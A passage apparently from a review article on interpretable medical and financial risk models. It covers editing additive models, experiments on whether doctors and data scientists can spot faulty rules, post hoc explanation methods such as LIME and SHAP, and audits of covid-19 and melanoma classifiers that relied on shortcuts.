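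That edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the editor. Two of the 28 had survived, but the edited model wrongly predicted that they would die, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004 (2 in 5,000). Even if the edit had made the model wrong about all 28, overall accuracy would have fallen by less than 0.006, so that measure is nearly useless for judging an edit to a small group. Wang and colleagues recommend looking at accuracy among the affected patients instead. The 5,000 patients came from the training data, so these figures don't show how the edited model would perform on new patients.

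The other edit smoothed a jump of 4.89% in the predicted risk of death between ages 86 and 87. Wang and colleagues worried that people aged 81 to 86 might miss care because their risk looked too low, so they interpolated the scores between 81 and 87. This treats the score at 87 as correct and raises the scores just below it. But if the jump comes from the way doctors treat patients over 85, as Caruana and colleagues thought possible, the scores from 87 upwards are the misleading ones. Nobody can tell from the curve alone which explanation is right.

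A jump can also be evidence of how doctors treat patients. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* uses the same kind of additive model to study treatment thresholds, partly because that model can detect sudden changes in risk that smoother models miss. If a jump comes from such a threshold, smoothing the curve hides the evidence without changing the practice.

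### How lenders already edit their models

Wang and colleagues also watched seven data scientists use the editor on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. Four of them worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. All seven had seen models in their own work learn patterns that made no sense to them, and most were already correcting such patterns in other ways.

Two of the finance participants said they had to remove odd patterns because American lenders must explain rejections to applicants, and some rejected applicants phone to ask for reasons. At one of their companies, a legal compliance team inspects the model and decides which inputs stay. Another finance participant trains many versions and picks an accurate one whose curves go in the expected direction. A third has a program that automatically smooths curves, forces them to rise or fall, and removes any effect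 of missing values. This participant found that removing small bumps and forcing a direction made models more accurate in use.

The participants disagreed about whether to edit the curve for debt-to-income ratio. The score for repaying the loan rose as the ratio went from 0% to 3%, stayed level, and then fell from 8% to 40%. Five participants thought the initial rise made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of them flattened it anyway. One wanted the curve to move in one direction and expected other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, to capture inexperience. The other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept the rise, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first.

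This differs from the asthma case, where the doctors changed a rule because acting on it would have been dangerous. Here two people removed a rule they believed correctly predicted who repays. There can be good reasons for that, but such an edit is a policy decision, and the company should record it as one.

One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Another thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern. But retraining this way also makes the result depend on the developer's expectations, and it may leave no record of rejected versions. The first participant liked the edit history because auditors could check it. Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards can't stop a user from adding bias or deliberately manipulating predictions.

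### What happened to the edited models

In 2022, Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance over time. There appears to be no published evidence that the hospital used the model, and no published results from the follow-up study. Wang's 2024 dissertation, *Democratizing Human-Centered AI with Visual Explanation and Interactive Guidance*, describes GAM Changer as "deployed by Microsoft", but this refers to the editor, not the sepsis model. Georgia Tech's article about the dissertation and its 2025 award, *Thesis on Human-Centered AI Earns Honors from International Computing Organization*, also covers the editor but doesn't mention a hospital.

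Hegselmann and colleagues tested their approach on records from an American hospital, but they retrained the model on those records first. The test therefore used new curves rather than the ones the Münster team had approved.

Neither project measured patient outcomes or had a comparison group. No second team read the same 85 functions, so nobody knows how many faults the first team missed or how many of its removals were mistakes. Hegselmann and colleagues say that identifying and removing the problem functions would have been impossible with a black box. This is convincing for removal, since a black box has no separate PTT function to take out, but less certain for identification. A team with the same histograms and a post hoc plot of PTT might also have noticed the changed procedure, but nobody tested this.

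### Other ways to build in expert knowledge

In 2025 and 2026, researchers continued to edit EBMs outside medicine. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that finds overshooting tops, the parts of storm clouds that rise above the rest, in satellite images. One of its curves had a spike at low brightness. The researchers first thought the model was using shadows, but when they highlighted the relevant parts of an image, they found that the spike came from something else, and they edited the curve. The Münster team had no such image to check its explanations against. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) applies similar edits to a model of how ground shifts sideways in earthquakes, changing only the curves for inputs with physical effects that engineers understand.

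Another approach limits how far experts can move a curve. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) approximates the set of additive models that are almost as accurate as the best one, and lets experts choose and modify curves within it. This partly addresses the worry about arbitrary edits, but it may not help with treatment confounding, where the harmful rule improves accuracy on the records. If the improvement is large enough, every model in the set will contain the rule.

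In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a prediction model as a short program of readable rules and then revise it in small steps. Their system keeps each valid version in a history much like GAM Changer's. But the medical knowledge comes from the language model, so clinicians would still have to review the result.

Clinicians can also contribute before a model is trained. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025) reworks a score that nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals use to estimate a patient's risk of falling. Preventive measures stop some high-risk patients from falling, so the records understate their risk, just as intensive care hid the risk from asthma. In structured review sessions, clinical experts therefore picked out, from 30 preventive measures,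 the 12 that staff should reserve for high-risk patients. Patients who consistently received many of the 12 counted as high-risk. These labels depend on staff having judged the risk correctly, which they didn't always do. Of 498 hospital stays with a fall, 108 were in the low-risk group.

Ganjkhanloo and colleagues also prohibited negative weights and, within groups such as age and medications, required a more serious level to count at least as much as a milder one. A rule against negative weights would have kept the asthma weight from going below zero, and it would still apply each time the hospital retrained the model. But with the asthma weight held at zero, the model could learn part of the false reduction in risk through inputs such as wheezing, unless the developers restricted those too.

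## Experiments on whether experts can read rules and find faults

The Münster reviewers had no list of known faults to check against, so nobody could count the faults they missed. Experimenters can solve this problem by planting a fault or asking questions with known answers. Some experiments imitate review of a whole model before deployment. Others imitate bedside use, one case at a time, so they are weaker evidence about review.

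### Twelve doctors and eight curves

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) simulated a review before deployment. Twelve doctors from the Münster hospital watched a ten-minute video about additive models and then worked through eight risk functions from a GA2M that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The researchers had picked four functions that fit medical knowledge and four that contradict it.

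The doctors first read numbers off the curves and got 91% right. They then judged statements about each function, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 a minute carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. Of these 360 answers, 83% were right. Guessing would get half right, so 83% is about the score of a group that knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. Specialists scored 89% and junior doctors 78%. The median doctor felt "certain" of understanding the functions, and Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate their understanding.

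Each doctor also said whether the model should include each function, and here they hardly agreed at all. The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If, for example, 60% of all votes are for inclusion, two votes drawn at random will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and that rate of disagreement gives an alpha of 0. If two doctors looking at the same function differ only 12% of the time, alpha is 1 − 12/48, or 0.75. The twelve doctors had an alpha of 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10), so knowing that one doctor had rejected a function barely helped to predict whether another would.

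Reading a rule and judging it are different skills. A doctor can answer a reading question from the plot alone. To judge the rule, the doctor has to compare the curve with medical knowledge, work out why the records show that pattern, consider how the hospital will use the prediction, and decide how bad a curve must be to justify removing it. A doctor can read the asthma curve perfectly and still keep it, because the pattern in the records is real.

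Hegselmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to different standards. Some doctors kept most functions and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only the functions that matched what they knew. Different standards probably explain only part of the disagreement. If the doctors had ranked the functions alike and differed only in how many they excluded, the worst functions would have received the most votes for exclusion, and alpha would normally have been well above zero. The research team had also found it difficult to decide which functions contradicted medical knowledge.

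This was a hard test of agreement, though, because the questionnaire asked only whether the doctor would include the function and gave no criteria. A committee that settles its criteria first and argues over borderline cases, as the Münster team did in 2022, may well agree more often. But a hospital that asks a single doctor to review a model should expect the result to depend heavily on which doctor it asks.

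The doctors complained most about zigzags, in which small changes in a measurement move the risk up and down, and about pair functions with only a faint pattern. The software had divided inputs into as many as 256 steps, some too narrow to see, and the researchers suggest using fewer. Overlapping inputs were also a problem. The model had separate functions for the total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, and for each of its component scores, so a reviewer had to read several curves together to know how the model used a patient's level of consciousness.

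### Data scientists and planted faults

Data scientists know much more about models than doctors do, though less about medicine. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes how eleven data scientists at a large technology company examined a model before deployment. The model used American census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants had an EBM, and five had a black-box model of boosted trees with SHAP plots. The researchers had built six problems into the task.

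Ten participants saw that a model of 1994 incomes might not suit the present, and eight saw that 20 misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model. Participants did much worse on the four faults in the data, finding them 11 times out of a possible 44. Four noticed something wrong with the ages, where the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average, 38. Three noticed that the data recorded education twice, three noticed the arbitrary bands for working hours, and one noticed that federal employees appeared under three different names.

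A real review would be harder, because the researchers asked a question about each affected input and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The false ages produced a spike in predicted income at age 38, and one participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The Münster doctors had noticed themselves doing something similar when they explained curves without clear evidence.

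Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists about the same two models. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to be the most important. People with the EBM read the plots more accurately than people with SHAP, and with less effort. Among those who saw rearranged names, people with the EBM were also less confident that the model was reasonable. But few people in any group mentioned suspicions, and the groups did not differ in how ready they thought the model was for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants rated its readiness above neutral. Caruana co-wrote the paper, so a bias against additive models is unlikely.

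Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, compared people with and without interpretability tools. They gave 119 practitioners the same census data, with the false ages and the duplicate education input, and asked five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. One group got a boosted-tree model and had to find or write code to examine it. The others got plots from an EBM, SHAP plots of a black box, or an interactive dashboard built on one of these.

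| Tool | Minutes on the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made plots | 19.7 | 59% |
| EBM plots | 3.9 | 44% |
| SHAP plots | 4.6 | 42% |
| Dashboard with EBM | 3.3 | 41% |
| Dashboard with SHAP | 4.6 | 42% |

Random guessing would score 40%, because each question had five options and the researchers counted two of them as correct. The four groups with tools scored barely higher than that. Their wrong answers were mostly the option that stood out on the plot.

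It doesn't follow that readable models make people worse at review, because the group without plots also spent four to six times as long on the questions, read more documentation and wrote more of its own code. The plots may have misled people or just let them stop early. If they stopped early, slowing them down might help. The participants with EBM plots spent less than a minute on each question, whereas the Münster reviewers spent about three minutes on each function and discussed it.

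Experience with machine learning seems to help. In the 2020 survey, people with more years of it read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and similarly found that curiosity drove the novices, while efficiency and caution drove the experts. A doctor on a review committee is usually an expert in medicine but a novice with models, so it is hard to know whether to compare them with the novices or the experts.

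### Faults that nobody suspects

The data scientists were asked about the right input, which gave them a hint. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens without one. They worry about cases such as a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays from a hospital's tag in the image. The tag is a spurious cue, meaning it correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it.

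In one experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated models that identify dog breeds. Some of the models were sound and others depended on a planted cue. Participants said how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only one of two groups about possible cues.

Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds. SmoothGrad produces a heat map of the pixels that most affect the model's answer. TCAV scores how strongly the answer depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. The third method ranks the training images by their influence on the answer. The table gives the median ratings.

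| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who didn't know about the cue. Two of the methods did lower the faulty model's rating to 3, against 4 for the sound one, which might mean the explanations made people hesitate. But a one-point difference is weak evidence here, because people who knew about the cues and had no explanation gave the faulty model a higher median rating than the sound one. The only rating below the midpoint came from people who had TCAV and already knew what to look for. TCAV depends on that knowledge, because it gives a score for a hospital tag only if the user thinks to test for one.

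*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to score explanation methods on this task and argues that some of them may be able to expose unknown cues. People might still not notice those cues.

A reviewer checking an additive model curve by curve would come across such a cue even without suspecting it, provided the cue was one of the inputs. This doesn't help with X-rays, where the inputs are pixels and the tag isn't one of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about image models than about the risk models that hospitals build from tables of records.

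### One case at a time

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested something closer to bedside use, but with members of the public and apartment prices. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated what New York apartments had sold for. Everyone saw the same apartments, and those given a linear model to help them saw the same predictions, but only some could see the model's weights. One weight added $350,000 for each bathroom. Near the end, participants saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000.

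People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to those of an ordinary American town. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, where the model's price was also too high, people with no model did best in both experiments. On ordinary apartments, people did better with a model than without one, and would have done better still by copying its predictions.

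Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights drew attention away from the odd apartment, and two further experiments support this. In the third, participants wrote down their own price for every apartment before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual number of bathrooms. With the message, both groups corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

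However, the researchers had themselves seen from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this fault. They say that this would have been harder with a black box. Visible weights therefore helped the researchers examine the model beforehand, although in the same project the weights hindered people who used the model one case at a time. The researchers' success is an anecdote, but it is a good reason to treat reviewing a model and using it as different situations.

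For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations, and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each clinician also diagnosed two cases without AI as a baseline.

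A standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. When a systematically biased model replaced it, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. The explanations showed signs of the bias, highlighting irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

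More recent evidence on AI explanations for clinicians is mixed and mostly weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

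That comparison doesn't separate out the cases in which the AI was wrong, which matter most for finding faults. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) reports those cases separately. Its participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, and wrong predictions either made no significant difference or misled them. Their confidence fell by 0.154 on average when a wrong prediction came with an explanation, and by 0.056 when it didn't. The larger drop with explanations is in the right direction, but the uncertainty was large. Some studies can't address the question. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), for example, used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct.

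### From the bedside to the review meeting

The apartment result doesn't apply directly to expert review, because the weights did harm by distracting people from an unusual case, and a reviewer studying a whole model has no case to overlook. But reviewers' attention is probably limited too. In the first two experiments, people who could see all eight weights of the larger model were the worst at predicting both its answers and the real prices, and a committee reading 85 curves has far more to take in.

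The third apartment experiment also suggests an easy precaution. Reviewers could sketch the curve they expect for each input before they look at the model's. They would then have to explain any difference, and might find it harder to justify a strange curve. None of these experiments tested this with risk functions.

The result from Jabbour and colleagues weakens the case for relying on clinicians to catch a biased model that gets through review, since they may not notice the bias even with the evidence on the screen. The same clinicians might do better as reviewers. They could put one highlighted bone down to chance, but after going through a hundred images they can notice that the highlights keep falling on bones.

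The older figures, 83% from 2020 and 44% from 2024, also need some caution because they come from particular plots and training, and better displays could improve both. The newer experiments with clinicians don't update these figures because they showed clinicians single cases rather than whole models.

### Results against the five steps of review

Most of these experiments made the first step of seeing the rule easy by putting the plots on the screen. The work on spurious cues is the exception, because a reviewer can see from a heat map that a model depends on a hospital tag only by looking at an image that contains the tag and asking about the diagnosis that goes with it.

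How well people do at the second step, understanding the rule, depends on how researchers test it. The Münster doctors did fairly well on true-or-false statements. Kaur and colleagues set a harder test in their 2020 survey by asking data scientists to describe in their own words what the score on a curve meant. Only 1.9% could do so accurately, and another 7.5% were partly right. Almost half did not understand it at all, and many of these thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. A reviewer who can see that a curve goes up but doesn't know what it adds to may be able to catch a curve that slopes the wrong way, but doesn't know enough to decide how far to move one.

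People did worst at the third step, judging whether a rule is wrong. The doctors could read the functions but disagreed about which to keep, and the data scientists looked at planted faults and accepted them. A readable model lets reviewers object to its rules, but in these experiments they often didn't.

None of the experiments covers the last two steps, changing the rule and knowing what the change did. The twelve doctors voted on functions, but Hegselmann and colleagues did not build the models those votes would have produced or measure their performance.

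The most useful trial of whether interpretability itself helps would give similar experts the same task and the same planted faults, with an interpretable model for one group and a black box for the other. The two studies by Kaur and colleagues come closest. In the 2020 study, the EBM and the black box had nearly the same accuracy on the census data (90.7% and 90.4%), and people with the EBM were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model. The counts of planted faults don't show whether the EBM helped, because the researchers report them for all eleven participants together. In the 2024 study, the groups with EBM plots and SHAP plots gave almost the same number of correct answers.

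Both studies used data scientists, and neither let them repair the models, which is where an additive model should have its clearest advantage. The conditions were also favorable to the black box. With a small table of familiar inputs, SHAP can plot the effect of age as a pattern much like an EBM's curve, which it can't do for an image model, so both groups had a similar picture of the same fault.

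## Auditing black-box models with explanations and tests

An expert who can't read a model's rules can still try inputs and study the outputs. Most post hoc explanation methods automate this kind of experiment. They differ in which inputs they try and how they summarize the outputs, and both choices affect which faults an expert can find.

### How the explanations work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. It makes thousands of altered copies of a case, for instance by deleting random words from a document or graying out random patches of a photo. It runs the black box on every copy and then fits a short linear model to the answers. Formally, LIME looks for the explanation g with the smallest value of

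L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, πₓ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original case x, L measures how badly g matches f on the weighted copies, and Ω penalizes long explanations. To check the method, Ribeiro and colleagues ran it on readable models that used at most ten words per document, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of them.

LIME can't reveal some rules. If a model labels sepia photos as "retro", graying out patches won't show this, because the tint covers the whole photo. LIME also generates its altered copies of the input at random, so two runs can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook the uncertainty in its explanations.

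SHAP splits a prediction among the inputs by adding them one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the formula from game theory:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the model's average prediction given only the inputs in S. The sum runs over all such sets. φᵢ is the average change in the prediction from adding input i, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs. The 46 inputs of the pneumonia data form about 70 trillion sets, so for most models the software has to estimate φᵢ.

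Two invented models illustrate what the averaging hides. Both use fever and low blood pressure to predict a patient's risk of death. For simplicity, the baseline is one patient with neither condition, whereas SHAP normally uses an average over many patients.

| Patient has | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Fever only | 14% | 19% |
| Low blood pressure only | 16% | 21% |
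| Both | 30% | 30% |

For a patient with both fever and low blood pressure, fever raises model A's predicted risk by 4 points if it is counted first and 14 if it is counted second, so its SHAP value is the average, +9. Low blood pressure gets +11, the average of 16 and 6. Model B also gives +9 and +11. But removing the fever from the patient's record lowers the predicted risk by 14 points in model A and 9 in model B. A reviewer who saw just the SHAP values for this patient couldn't tell the two models apart.

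Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP's way of splitting a prediction among its inputs is the only one with three properties they wanted, such as contributions that add up to the prediction. But the split may not answer a reviewer's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can be no better than guessing at showing whether a prediction would rise or fall if an input changed. An input can also have a SHAP value of zero and still affect the prediction. Suppose predicted risk rises steeply with temperature, and temperature doesn't interact with the other inputs. If a patient's temperature contributes exactly the average amount to predicted risk, its SHAP value is zero, although one more degree would raise the risk considerably.

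The theorem covers the worst case, because it requires the user's inference to hold for every model of the given kind. Inferences about many real models may fail less often, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out, as the pneumonia team could have done for asthma.

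For images, the usual explanation is a heat map of the pixels that matter most to the prediction. The simplest kind measures how much the prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly. Rudin objects that a heat map shows which part of an image matters but not how the network uses it. In her example, the maps explaining "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same photo look essentially the same.

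Adebayo and colleagues also tested heat maps on networks with known faults. They pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained networks to estimate bone age. To confirm that a network depended on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had put in other age groups. A network counted as faulty if it then put more than 85% of these in the youngest group, and as sound if it put fewer than 10% there. Heat maps for the faulty networks highlighted the tag when the image contained it. They worked less well when the planted cue was a blurred background, and on images without a cue they didn't reliably distinguish faulty networks from sound ones. They could also wrongly suggest that a sound network depended on a cue.

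An auditor can study a black box across all cases at once by training a surrogate, a readable model such as a short decision tree, to copy its answers, and then reading the surrogate. Rudin notes that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time. It can also reach the same answers using different factors. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a secret tool for predicting rearrest, and concluded from the weight on race that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race, and that the surrogate couldn't show whether it did.

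### What a partial explanation is good for

Rudin's main argument applies to every post hoc method. An explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the reviewer doesn't know where. The developers of these methods largely accept the premise. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and ask only that it be accurate near the case in question. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

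A reviewer can find a fault in a model from explanations of individual predictions, without an explanation of the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanations of individual posts showed that the classifier was using words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number predicted the diagnosis. A reviewer could spot this problem from an explanation that listed the ID number.

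An explanation can suggest a possible fault, which a reviewer can then test for on the model itself. It can't show that the model has no faults, because a fault may be in the part that the explanation left out. Someone who reads all 56 terms of the pneumonia model, by contrast, has seen everything the model does, though they might misjudge some of the terms. A model's owner can also deliberately produce explanations that hide what the model depends on.

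### Covid-19 detectors and the markers on X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that could detect covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited this work by training their own networks with similar designs and data. Many of the training sets took covid images from one source and the rest from another, an obvious weakness because a network could separate the two groups of patients using any difference between the sources. The auditors' version combined 408 X-rays of covid patients from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 other X-rays from a single American hospital.

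The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked for less worrying explanations. Simpler networks did no better. The web images might also have shown more obvious disease, so the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19 in it, but the gap remained.

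A drop in accuracy doesn't identify the fault, so DeGrave and colleagues turned to explanations. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers for left and right, arrows, and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to turn ordinary X-rays into covid-like ones and back. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

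Because heat maps can give false alarms, the most convincing evidence came from direct tests. The auditors swapped the side markers between an X-ray of a patient with covid-19 and one of a patient without it. The log-odds of covid-19 fell by 5.63 for the patient who had it and rose by 13.85 for the one who didn't, an increase that multiplies the odds by about a million. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the covid patient's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the other patient's score as much. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the covid images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

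A hospital that tested such a network only on outside patients could still miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex at new hospitals too. If men are more likely to have covid-19 at both the old and the new hospital, a network can score well at both partly by recognizing men. Half of the performance came from shortcuts that failed at new hospitals, and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that still worked there, so they conclude that only a minority came from real signs of the disease, though they didn't measure that share directly.

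They also did not find every possible shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests the data instead of the model. Each of its detectors responds to one kind of shortcut, and if a detector can tell covid images from the rest better than chance, a network could use that shortcut too. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Sharpness and contrast are properties of the whole image, so a heat map is unlikely to reveal that a network uses them.

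### Skin classifiers and generated images

Heat maps are also a poor fit for skin images, where color, texture and pattern overlap in the same spot. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore asked dermatologists to compare generated images. They audited five classifiers designed to tell melanoma from harmless look-alikes: two academic ones, two from smartphone apps, and one they built to resemble the winner of a public competition. A journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared in 2023.

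For each classifier, they trained a generator that turns a photo into two altered versions, called counterfactuals. Both stay as close to the original as possible, but the classifier rates one as benign and the other as malignant. An earlier form of the technique could also change features that didn't affect the classifier's output, so the team modified it to alter only those that moved the output in the intended direction. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of these images, shown in pairs and in random order, without knowing how the classifier had rated each one. For each pair, they recorded which image looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

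The most common difference, found in most pairs, was the darkness of the lesion. The classifiers generally treated darker lesions as more dangerous, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier, on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Its training data contained no such images.

The dermatologists also found differences in the skin around the lesion. Brown spots there shifted some classifiers' predictions toward benign and others' toward malignant. Hair, skin texture and a pink tint across the whole image also affected several classifiers. The tint probably reflects lighting or camera settings. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed its effect by shifting the colors of 20,260 images. DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, one of the apps, rated them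 as more malignant. A change in lighting could therefore shift the two classifiers' predictions in opposite directions for the same patient.

Tint was the only attribute the auditors could test this way, because no reliable method exists for adding, say, an irregular pigment pattern to a lesion without changing anything else. The most worrying finding, that darker skin around the lesion consistently went with malignant ratings, is also the least settled. The generators can mix up skin tone and lighting, so the images don't show which one the classifiers respond to. The audit could also miss features that are rare in the images or that a dermatologist wouldn't notice or have a word for. It covered only models the auditors could get, since the developers of some other prominent classifiers declined to share theirs.

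Agreement with experts was a poor guide to accuracy. Scanoma matched the dermatologists' judgments most closely about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers diagnosed better. A reviewer who approves a model because its reasons look familiar could choose a less accurate one.

Researchers have since used generated images in other fields. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* applies the idea to microscope slides of tumors. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated images of the retina from real ones. Realistic images are easier to judge, but realism doesn't prove that the classifier depends on every visible change, so auditors still have to check that on the classifier.

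### Correcting a model without readable rules

When a reviewer deletes an asthma term of −0.4 from an additive model, the log-odds rise by exactly 0.4 for every patient with asthma and stay the same for everyone else. The reviewer knows this before running any tests, though not whether the change is good for patients. Most ways of correcting a neural network don't let a reviewer know in advance, with comparable certainty, whose predictions will change and by how much.

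The most common correction is to retrain the network on better data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that less biased data can reduce shortcuts, but that more data doesn't necessarily help. The auditors of the covid-19 detectors also trained networks entirely on X-rays from the Valencia region, expecting fewer shortcuts, but these networks again did well on X-rays from familiar sources and badly on others. Retraining can change every weight in the network and therefore every patient's prediction, so the reviewers have to repeat the whole audit.

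Removing inputs is more targeted, and people without technical training can do it. Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME's explanations of the atheism classifier to ten people recruited online, who marked words that shouldn't matter. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and gave the results to new participants for two more rounds. After about 11 minutes of work per classifier and about 200 deleted words, the classifiers did much better on the separate web pages.

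But a model can replace a deleted input with another that carries the same information, just as wheezing can stand in for asthma. After the message headers were removed, the atheism classifier used the names of frequent posters. Developers can remove everything except the lungs from X-rays, which eliminates the side markers but leaves differences in sharpness and contrast. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes an earlier study that isolated the lungs and still found signs of bias from the source of the images.

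Constraints can provide guarantees when a model's inputs are named variables. A developer can train some black-box models so that predicted risk never falls when a chosen input rises, much like the ban on negative weights in the Johns Hopkins fall-risk score. As with that score, the effect that the constraint forbids can still enter through related inputs. An image has no "side marker" input to constrain, but developers can steer training less directly. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes a method for brain scans that uses counterfactual maps to guide further training. This may improve the network, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will avoid any particular behavior.

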